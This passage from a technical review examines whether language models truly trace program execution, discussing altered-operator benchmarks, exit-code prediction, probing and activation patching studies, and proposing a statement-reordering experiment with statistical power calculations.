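The prompts for the ordinary version also contained the full rules, so the extra text can't explain the drops. The length of the new symbols doesn't seem to explain them either. The symbols took up more tokens than ordinary operators, but GPT-4o mini scored no better with symbols that were each a single token.

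Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on what they have learned about symbols instead of the rules they are given. This fits most of the results in the table, but not those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy barely fell when operators were swapped. That model dates from 2025, so today's best models can presumably follow swapped rules too, at least on short programs. Long programs were much harder. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini got 69% right under ordinary rules, but only 26% with swapped operators in K notation and 39% in small-step notation.

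A model that executed every program flawlessly but kept the operators' ordinary meanings would score close to zero with swapped operators, because it would be right only when the swap made no difference. Llama's scores of 2% and 3% are consistent with this, as are the results for Qwen2.5 14B in K notation. Step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen's score under ordinary rules from 27% to 70%, but lowered its score with swapped operators from 6% to 2%. Reasoning apparently made it better at executing programs, but it still used the ordinary rules when the operators were swapped.

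These failures therefore don't show that the models can't trace code. It would help to know how many of the wrong answers match what the same code would output under ordinary rules. If most do, and the models hadn't seen the programs before, they must have worked those answers out.

The researchers also asked for complete traces, with every intermediate state and every rule applied. Only four models got any trace entirely right, and the best score was 35%. Gemini scored 32% under ordinary small-step rules and 35% under both altered versions, so the altered rules weren't the main difficulty. The median program takes about 20 steps. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently, would produce a flawless trace of that length only about 36% of the time.

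### Predicting whether a program fails

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) used the same language for a task with a much shorter answer. An exit code is a number that a program returns to the operating system to report success or failure. In the paper's version, a model predicts whether a program will succeed or stop with an error and, if it stops, which rule describes the error.

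They started with 491 working programs and made five broken versions of each. The errors were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero (written with `%`), and the use of an undeclared variable. They tested nine open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are some of the scores on the versions of the 162 human-written programs, where random guessing would score about 18%:

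| Model | K: ordinary | K: swapped | K: new symbols | Small-step: ordinary | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99% | 77% | 98% | 98% | 71% | 88% |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning step by step | 99% | 79% | 91% | 99% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, reasoning step by step | 99% | 81% | 72% | 97% | 78% | 68% |
| Ministral 3 14B, answering directly | 90% | 75% | 32% | 87% | 78% | 45% |

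The high scores under ordinary rules are weak evidence of tracing, because a reader can often spot these errors without running anything. In one example, the faulty line is `a = (3045 / 0)`.

DeepSeek-Qwen scored 71% and 77% with swapped operators, far above its 3% and 21% in the first study, but a model that completely ignored the new rules and made no other mistakes would score about 83%. The swap directly affects only one of the five errors, division by zero. It doesn't change `break`, `continue`, `%` or variable declarations. Division by zero now looks like multiplication by zero, as in `a = (3045 * 0)`, which seems harmless under the ordinary meanings. Programs with this error make up a sixth of the test.

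Every model that scored at least 96% under ordinary rules scored between 71% and 81% after the swap. These results are therefore no evidence that the models applied the new meanings at all. Marinov and colleagues also found that accuracy on division by zero dropped after the swap, and suggest that training biased the models towards the standard meaning. Some other errors probably arose because swapped comparisons changed which lines seemed to run.

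The design also explains why the studies appear to conflict. In the first, swapped operators usually did more harm than new symbols. In the second, the median drop on human-written programs was larger for new symbols (32 points) than for swapped operators (19 points). But the new symbols disguise `break`, `continue`, `/` and `%`, which are involved in four of the five errors, whereas the swap disguises only one. Even so, two of the three strongest models did better with new symbols than with swapped operators.

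The scoring is also strict. In one case, DeepSeek-Qwen correctly recognised that a program took a remainder after dividing by zero, but its answer counted as wrong because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23.

### Is overriding a habit a separate skill?

People also find it hard to suppress a habit. They take longer to name the colour of blue ink when it spells the word "red", although they know both colours. A programmer who had to read `+` as subtraction would make mistakes too, but nobody would conclude that they didn't understand ordinary code. On this view, altered-rule tests measure how well a model suppresses what it has learned, which is a separate skill from working out what code does.

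Thimmaiah and colleagues first gave the models multiple-choice questions on matching formal rules to English descriptions, and most models answered nearly all of them correctly, even for the altered rules. These models could interpret a rule when asked about it, but often didn't apply it while executing a program. With swapped operators, QwQ scored 71% in one notation and 7% in the other. Its scores under ordinary rules were identical in both notations, so a difference in its ability to trace code can hardly explain the gap.

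The comparison with people has limits, though, because a programmer with a written list of the new meanings and plenty of time would slip occasionally but wouldn't get 97% of short programs wrong. A model that does is mostly failing to use the new rules. This is a serious failure to follow instructions and would matter in real code that redefines operators, but it doesn't show whether the model can trace programs in the language it knows.

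Unfamiliar symbols largely avoid the objection, because they have no old meaning to suppress. DeepSeek-Qwen got every final value right in 72% to 77% of the programs that used them, so it can evidently work with definitions it has only just seen. But replacing symbols doesn't change what a program does. If a new symbol stands for `+`, the six-line example still returns 7, and a model could translate the program back into familiar notation and recall the answer. The random variable names make that less likely in this study, but only a change that produces a new result, like 26, rules it out.

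### Reading a model's state and changing it

Another approach is to look inside the model. For each piece of text, the model keeps a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Researchers call the list at any one layer an *activation*, and they can read or change its numbers.

*Probing* tests whether a model's activations contain particular information. To look for the value of `a` in programs like the six-line example, a researcher would run the model on thousands of programs, save the activation at the end of the line `a = a * 2` each time, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict `a` from it. If the probe predicts `a` correctly in new programs, the activation contains information about `a`. But the model might never use that information, and the probe might have done some of the calculation itself.

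*Intervention* changes a model's activations. If the first line of the example were `a = 4` instead of `a = 3`, the program would return 9 instead of 7. In the most common method, *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on both versions and copies an activation from the `a = 4` run into the same place in the `a = 3` run. If the answer changes from 7 to 9, that activation carried information about `a`, and the model used it. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it shows an effect on the answer. *PatchLens* (2026) also distinguishes between what a model represents and what it uses.

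Patching can miss part of how a model reaches its answer, because several places in the model can carry information together and researchers usually change only one at a time. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analyzes this limit mathematically for one simplified family of possible mechanisms. When two places are involved, patching one at a time misses 30% of the dimensions along which the mechanisms can vary. With five places, it misses 71.4%.

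### The simulated robot again

The probes that Jin and Rinard trained to read a simulated robot's state became more accurate as the model got better at writing programs. For the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs were correct, and it often repeated itself. Its programs then became much more varied, but only 25% were correct three-quarters of the way through training. That share rose to 92.4% in the last quarter.

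During the second half, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose together, with R² between 0.82 and 0.90. This is consistent with the model learning to represent the robot's state in order to write correct programs. However, any two things that improve steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated.

Their check on whether the probes, rather than the model, worked out the results is more informative. If the activations held only a list of commands, new probes trained on the same activations but with altered command meanings should have done about as well as the original probes. The table shows the accuracy of each type of probe.

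| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right turns exchanged | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The larger drops, in the last column, may reflect an unfair comparison. Two of the original commands pick up or put down a marker, which changes neither the robot's position nor its direction. After the reassignment, those commands turn the robot, so all five commands can affect its position or direction. A probe working from a plain list of commands would have to track more of them and would probably do worse too.

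Exchanging left and right is fairer because the task stays equally difficult, but the best probe lost only 1.7 points with this change. A small loss is also expected if the model does represent the robot's real path, since the new path is roughly its mirror image and a probe could learn to convert one into the other. The results favour Jin and Rinard's conclusion, though less decisively than the last column suggests.

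Jin and Rinard call this experiment an intervention, but it changed what the probes had to predict, not the model's activations. It therefore can't show whether the model uses the robot's state.

### From first-line guesses to chains of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did change activations. They trained a small transformer, with 37.8 million parameters, on programs of 16 assignments followed by a question about one variable. A shortened version might look like this:

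```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, because `z` gets its value from `q`, which gets it from `b`. The line `k = 3` is a distraction. In the real programs, the model had to follow chains of up to four assignments and ignore chains that didn't lead to the answer.

The model went through three phases. At first it learned only that the answer should be a number, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, mostly because it had learned to answer with the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This often worked because the random process that generated the programs tended to start long chains near the top. Finally, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%. Five more training runs with different random starting points went through the same phases.

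To find out how the final model worked, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and copied activations from the changed program into the original run. When the answer wasn't near the top of the program, the number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next in successive layers, then to the question at the end. The researchers also found one group of patterns in the activations that encoded values and another that encoded variable names. Swapping only the value patterns changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name patterns did so in 87%. This is good evidence that the model follows assignments, although the researchers could trace the number only partway along four-step chains.

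However, the model usually still used the old shortcut when the answer was on the first line, sending that number straight to the end in the earliest layers. On programs of the usual length, its answers didn't show which method it had used, because the shortcut and the chain-following method were both right. On programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on the first line but stayed high if it was further down. The chain-following method also worked on chains of up to 13 steps, far longer than any in training.

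In the short program above, swapping `b = 8` and `k = 3` is a legal reordering that moves the answer from the first line to the second. In a full-length program, such a swap could make the model change methods without changing its answer, and a stability test would miss the change. In a ten-line program, the same swap could turn a wrong answer into a right one. The researchers didn't test reorderings, but their results suggest that the same model can follow dependencies or rely on line positions, depending on the program.

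The study also shows why a failed probe is weak evidence that a model isn't tracing. When Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the value of every variable after each line, the best one got the complete state right only 8.9% of the time. The model apparently follows only the assignments it needs, much as a dependence graph can be run to compute only the values that something uses. But its task never requires arithmetic, so even this well-studied model couldn't handle the six-line example.

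### Similar methods in larger code models

In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to four larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They wrote 45 short Python functions and made two altered versions of each. In one, they changed a name or comment to contradict the code, for example by replacing "even" with "odd". In the other, they changed the code instead.

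The models predicted the output correctly for 73% to 89% of the original functions but only 33% to 64% of the contradictory ones, and many wrong answers matched the misleading name or comment. The drop is probably larger than it would be on typical code, because the researchers kept only functions whose altered versions misled at least one of the four models. Still, a model that relies this much on names and comments could easily be stable under legal reorderings, which leave both unchanged.

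Patching showed where the conflicting information went, with strong effects at the changed words in early layers, at a few other words in the middle layers, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. The early and late effects are almost inevitable, because the prompts differ only at the changed words and the model has to produce its answer from the end of the prompt. In the middle layers, patching typically had a substantial effect at only one other word, which suggests that the information takes a fairly narrow route through the model.

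Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, come closest to studying a meaning-preserving change through models' internal activations. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 15 other models on short Python programs with single-digit answers. At each layer, they checked whether a probe could read the correct answer from that layer's activation. They also copied the activation into a prompt that contained the question but no code, to see whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from it.

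In Qwen, which has 28 layers, a probe could read the answer from the activations an average of about 11 layers before the model itself could use it. Part of this gap between what the model represents and what it can use could come from lucky guesses, since a probe that guesses digits at random has a good chance of being right at one layer or more. But the main findings held when the researchers required correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

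They then compared programs containing a loop with equivalent programs that wrote out each iteration separately. A probe could read the answer at about the same depth for both forms. The difference arose later, as the model converted that information into a form it could use. If this is typical, a model whose answer changes after a harmless rewrite may sometimes have worked out the right result but failed to output it.

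None of these studies tests legal reorderings, and as of early December 2026, no published study appears to have used probing or patching to do so in a large code model. This may be partly because patching is easiest when two programs match word for word except at one point, as in the programs Abdelsalam and colleagues built. After a reordering, the same statement sits in a different place and follows different text, so researchers would have to match activations by statement instead of by position. Wu and colleagues did something similar when they tracked a number along a chain wherever its lines appeared.

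## What experiment would tell the explanations apart?

No published study appears to make all the comparisons needed to distinguish tracing from imitations of it. Spiess and colleagues come closest, since they check predicted outputs against what the programs return and apply a paired statistical test. The experiment proposed here adds reorderings that preserve dependencies, reorderings that break them, and altered language rules. Each part comes from a method that researchers have already used.

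### Programs and versions

Most of the programs should be new, so that no model can have memorized them. A script can generate them from assignments and simple `if` statements, using whole numbers and neutral variable names such as `a` and `q`. The programs should leave out lists, function calls, printing and anything that might crash, because these cause nearly all the exceptions to the rules for safe swaps. The script should produce a new set for each round of testing, because published programs soon end up in training data.

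For comparison, the experiment includes a smaller set of well-known programs, such as textbook sorting routines, each shown once with its usual names and once with neutral ones.

Hooda and colleagues set three requirements for such edits. The effect on the right answer must be predictable, the edited program must look like code someone might write, and the edit should change as little else as possible. To meet the last requirement, the script can list every pair of neighbouring statements, check each for dependencies, and choose one legal swap and one breaking swap that are close together. For larger edits, it can generate legal orders by random topological sorting, as Chen and colleagues do, then look for a breaking order that moves the same number of lines equally far.

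Operand swaps need similar care. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* describes a cautious rule for hardware designs that reverses operands only within a group joined by one operator, so `a && b && c` becomes `c && b && a`. The same rule works for sums and products of whole numbers. Swapping the sides of a subtraction, or of a `<` without changing it to `>`, gives a harmful version to compare with the harmless one.

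Here is the six-line example in every version:

| Version | Edit | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 7 |
| Legal reordering | `b = 5` moves below `a = a * 2` | 7 |
| Breaking reordering | `b = b - 1` moves above `c = a + b` | 6 |
| Breaking reordering | `c = a + b` moves above `a = a * 2` | 4 |
| Harmless operand swap | `c = a + b` becomes `c = b + a` | 7 |
| Harmful operand swap | `return c - b` becomes `return b - c` | −7 |
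| Altered rules | `+` means multiplication | 26 |

All three reorderings swap one pair of neighbouring lines. The prompt should state the language's rules for every version, as in the altered-rule studies.

The script then runs every version and rejects a program if a supposedly harmless edit changes the result or a harmful one doesn't. It is easy to miss a harmful edit that happens to leave the result unchanged. For example, if the altered rules exchanged `+` and `-`, the six-line example would still return 7, because `c` would become 6 − 5 = 1, `b` would become 5 + 1 = 6, and the last line would compute 6 + 1.

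Combining two edits can make wrong answers more informative. Suppose `b = b - 1` moves above `c = a + b` and `+` also means multiplication. Then `b` drops to 4, `c` becomes 6 × 4 = 24, and the program returns 20. A model's answer now suggests what it did:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 20 | Followed the new order and the new rule |
| 26 | Applied the new rule but kept the old order |
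| 6 | Followed the new order but still added |
| 7 | Ignored both changes |

The altered-rule studies counted answers like 6 as plain errors.

### What each kind of model should answer

The next table gives predictions for five imaginary models, assuming that the six-line example is a well-known program in a function called `seven` and that every model gets the original right. The second model puts the lines into the order its training makes most likely, then traces them. The fourth matches the input to the most similar program it has memorized, ignoring the function's name.

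| Imaginary model | Original and legal reordering (7) | Breaking reorderings (6 and 4) | `c = b + a` (7) | `return b - c` (−7) | `+` multiplies (26) | New programs with neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces execution | 7 | 6 and 4 | 7 | −7 | 26 | right on every version |
| Ignores the order of lines | 7 | 7 and 7 | 7 | −7 | 26 | right on some orders only |
| Reads names and other cues | 7 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | mostly wrong |
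| Recalls known programs | 7 | 7 and 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | mostly wrong |
| Trained only on legal reorderings | 7 | probably 7 and 7 | uncertain | uncertain | uncertain | stable under legal reorderings, perhaps wrong |

The second model is the most capable kind of order-blind model. A model that used only word counts would also miss the change from `c - b` to `b - c`. But even the most capable kind can't do well if the generator treats all orders alike. Of the 16 orders in which the five assignments run without crashing, six return 6, the most common result. A model that gives the same answer to all 16 can therefore be right at most 37.5% of the time, by answering 6.

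The fifth model is harder to predict because it is defined by how it was trained, not by how it answers. It was trained to keep its answer when lines move, with no examples where the answer should change. He and colleagues trained a real model partly this way, but a model with such training might also learn to trace, or to rely on names. The most likely sign of this training is high stability under legal reorderings but lower stability under operand swaps like `c = b + a`, even though both edits are harmless.

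These comparisons should separate the ten possible pairs:

| Pair | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|
| The tracing model and any of the other four | Breaking reorderings of new programs |
| The order-blind model and either the name reader or the recaller | Harmful operand swaps in well-known programs |
| The name reader and the recaller | Well-known programs with neutral names |
| The model trained on legal reorderings and any of the other three that don't trace | Legal reorderings against harmless operand swaps |

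Two of these comparisons may fail. If a model uses names to recall programs, removing the names disables both name reading and recall, so the comparison can't separate them. The last comparison fails if general training has already made a model stable under operand swaps. That model might behave just like the order-blind model, and researchers would need its training records or internal activity to tell the two apart.

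Behaviour also can't distinguish a model that traces the lines as written from one that first rearranges them into a standard legal order and then traces them, because both get every version right. This ambiguity matters less, since both models work out the result.

Before testing any large model, researchers should run the experiment on small systems whose methods they already know, such as an ordinary interpreter, a lookup table, a network with no information about line order, and a small model trained on legal swaps. If the scores don't distinguish these systems from each other, they won't distinguish more complicated ones.

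### Scoring the answers

An answer is right if it matches what the program returns under the stated rules. Changed answers, which Nguyen and colleagues measured, are still useful for calculating the separation score. But correctness should be the main result, because a model that changes its answer from 7 to 5 after a breaking reordering is still wrong.

A stricter score is the share of programs for which a model answers correctly on the original, the legal reordering and the breaking reordering. A model that ignores statement order would score zero, because it gives the same answer to all three versions and the breaking reordering requires a different one.

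Researchers also need to know how often answers change without any edit. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends running fixed inputs ten times or more and checking whether later changes fall outside the resulting range. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that even at temperature 0, when models were judging answers, verdicts flipped between identical runs 2.8% of the time for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. One question had a flip rate of 50%.

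The edited versions need repeated runs too. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), small differences in computation hardly affect words whose probability is near 0 or 1, but affect those between 0.2 and 0.8 a good deal. An edit that lowers a model's confidence in its answer will therefore make the answer noisier, so a noise baseline measured only on the original programs would be too low.

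For the main comparisons, *McNemar's test* suits the design because it compares two versions of the same program. It ignores programs that the model gets right in both versions or wrong in both. If *b* programs are right only after the legal reordering and *c* only after the breaking one, the test statistic is

z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

With *b* = 27 and *c* = 10, z is 17/√37, or about 2.8. That is above the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

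When few programs change category, the choice of statistical test can affect the conclusion. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions of the test. In one of its examples, a medical study, eight of 21 children changed category, seven in one direction and one in the other. The traditional exact test gives a p-value of 0.070, but the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives 0.039. The paper recommends mid-p because the exact test is too conservative. Mid-p's false-alarm rate never exceeded the intended 5% in the 9,595 scenarios the paper calculated.

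McNemar's test requires a single right-or-wrong result for each version of a program. If researchers average several runs, they can instead use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the programs to estimate how much the average difference in success rate between versions varies.

### Dependencies and distance

One overall score could hide where a model fails. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions, such as loop checks and `if` conditions, in each program run. Across their 14 models, accuracy was about 59% on runs with at most one decision and 34% on runs with more than 27. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse as the number of decisions increased. But programs with many decisions may also be harder in other ways, and a few programs account for many of the longest runs.

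A generator can keep program length fixed while separately varying the number of dependencies leading to the result (two, five or ten) and whether the dependent lines are next to each other or far apart. Researchers should then report accuracy for each combination.

How errors change with program length would help distinguish occasional slips from a missing ability. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, will finish about 90% of ten-step programs correctly and 61% of fifty-step programs. As programs get longer, its errors on legal and breaking versions should increase together. A model that ignores order will fail on breaking versions even when the programs are short.

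The generator can also create shortcuts. Wu and colleagues balanced their programs by the number of steps to the answer, but that didn't prevent the first-line shortcut. The experiment should therefore also balance the positions of the numbers that determine the result. A simple baseline that guesses from line positions would show whether the balancing had worked.

### How many programs would it take?

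Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference between paired scores. Let Δ be the true difference in accuracy between two versions, and let *d* be the share of programs for which exactly one version is right. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the formula becomes

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − Δ²) / Δ²

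Suppose a model gets 95% of legal reorderings right and 90% of breaking ones. Suppose also that 8% of programs are right only in the legal version and 3% only in the breaking version. Then Δ is 0.05 and *d* is 0.11, so

*N* = 7.84 × (0.11 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 ≈ 338

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) shows that the number of programs needed depends on how often the two scores agree, as well as on the size of the gap. If the figures were 6% and 1% instead of 8% and 3%, the gap would still be five points, but 212 programs would be enough. Smaller gaps require many more programs. The experiment would need about 1,560 to detect a two-point gap if 8% of programs in total were right in only one version.

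The basic estimate also assumes a single comparison and independent programs. The proposed experiment has at least four comparisons: original against legal reordering, legal against breaking reordering, harmless against harmful operand swap, and ordinary against altered rules. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by four raises the required number of programs from 338 to about 480. If the generator makes ten programs from each template, those ten will probably be similarly difficult. With a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 910. It would therefore be reasonable to use 1,000 new programs.

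Such adjustments can change conclusions. On MMLU-Pro, a large question-answering benchmark, Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small to measure reliably. The number rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

Kotawala also warns about a calculator shortcut that gives half the required number of items. Distinguishing accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.30 requires 1,028 items. Three common tools give 736 per group for unpaired data, and multiplying that by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing gives only 515.

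### Legal and breaking versions may not look equally natural

Hooda and colleagues assume that swapping independent statements doesn't affect how natural a program looks. That is probably close to true in many cases, but reorderings that break a program can make it look unnatural. For example, moving a line in a textbook sorting routine often leaves code that no competent programmer would write. A model might then fail because the code looks strange, or it might notice the change for the same reason without tracing the code.

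Researchers can avoid this problem with generated programs, because either ordering can serve as the original. In the six-line example, the version with `b = b - 1` above `c = a + b` is also a valid program, and it returns 6. For half of the generated programs, researchers can label that kind of version the original and treat the other as its breaking reordering. Any difference in appearance between originals and breaking reorderings should then cancel out on average.

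This doesn't work for well-known programs, since only one version of each is well known. For those programs, researchers could measure surprisal with a separate language model and compare legal and breaking versions that have about the same surprisal. The match would be imperfect, because the model under test may assign them different surprisal.

### Generated programs may be too simple

Even a perfect score on short arithmetic programs wouldn't show that a model can follow a large project with shared lists, exceptions and function calls. Spiess and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with CRUXEval, whose small, standalone functions may not reveal the trouble a model has managing state in larger systems.

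Using longer programs helps only partly. Marinov and colleagues used programs that people had adapted by hand (median 19 lines), programs that a language model had translated from C++ (median 106), and programs from an automatic generator (median 786). Models generally did worse on the longer sets, but these also differ in style and structure. A better experiment would vary length within one generator, then repeat the test on translated programs. It could then add features like shared lists one at a time, using execution to confirm every label.

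### Written reasoning and running the code

If a model may write out its reasoning, it can record `a = 6`, then `c = 11`, and use those values in later steps. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) studied multi-step arithmetic and found that models work out their answers during the written reasoning. A test that allows reasoning therefore measures whether a model can trace a program in writing, so measuring how much it can do without writing down intermediate values requires asking for an immediate answer.

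Researchers should test models both with and without step-by-step reasoning and report the results separately, because neither condition is the correct one. People trace code on paper too, and nobody takes that as a sign that they don't understand it. Some commercial models reason by default without showing it, so a model asked for a short answer may still reason first.

The experiment should switch tools off and, if the model's activity logs are available, confirm that it didn't use any. A model that runs the program in a Python interpreter will get every ordinary version right, including those whose reordering breaks a dependency, even if it couldn't have traced any of them itself. The versions where `+` means multiply would be harder, since Python would still add, but the model could replace `+` with `*` before running the program.

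### Very accurate models

Current frontier models may get nearly every short program right in every version. That would make it hard to rank models or measure small differences between edits, but the experiment could still test the rival explanations. A model that is right on 1,000 new programs, including versions with dependency-breaking reorderings or altered rules, can't be relying only on names, remembered answers or the lines without their order.

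The model could still use a shortcut when one is available and trace only when necessary, as the small model that Wu and colleagues trained did. To test for this, researchers can lengthen the programs until accuracy on the originals falls to about 80%, then compare the versions again. The numbers in the programs should stay small, or the experiment will partly measure mental arithmetic. Weak models need shorter programs, because a model that gets nearly everything wrong also leaves no room for accuracy to differ between versions.

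### Changing one variable inside the model

For the pairs that behaviour can't separate, researchers can change what a model represents about one variable and see which later results change. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, provide a method. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a series of moves and write the state after each one, part of which depended on the order of the moves. They then altered the model's internal representation of that part without changing the written text.

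If the model used the represented state, it should apply the next move to the altered value. In two versions of the task, it did so in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random changes confined to the same number of dimensions. When the researchers kept the altered state but changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match, so the edit hadn't just pushed the model towards one particular answer.

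The same test would work well on the six-line example. Suppose a model has just processed `a = a * 2`, and researchers change its represented value of `a` from 6 to 8. The final results should be as follows:

| Program | Result without the edit | Result with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 9 |
| `b = 5` moved below `a = a * 2` | 7 | 9 |
| `c = a + b` moved above `a = a * 2` | 4 | 4 |

In the first two programs, `c` becomes 8 + 5 = 13, and subtracting 4 leaves 9. In the third, `c` already has its value when the edit happens, so nothing should change. `b` should be 4 at the end of all three. If the model answers 9 for the third program too, the edit has probably affected its answer directly instead of changing the variable.

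Researchers can combine probing with patching to find the right place to edit, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) does. But an edit that produces the desired answer doesn't prove that they have found the right place. Shih and colleagues tried a common steering method, which adds an averaged pattern of activity to the model. It produced the target state in 64% of new cases in one version of the task, but at most 13.4% of the change's energy fell within the part of the activations that they had identified as holding the state.

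Their success may not carry over easily to other models. They had trained theirs to write down each state, and in the main tests they supplied the correct states up to the point of the edit. A model without that training might spread the value of `a` over many places, or not represent it until a later line needs it. In either case, a failed edit wouldn't show that the model can't trace. Only the companies that run closed models could do this part of the experiment on them, because outside researchers can't edit those models' internal activity.
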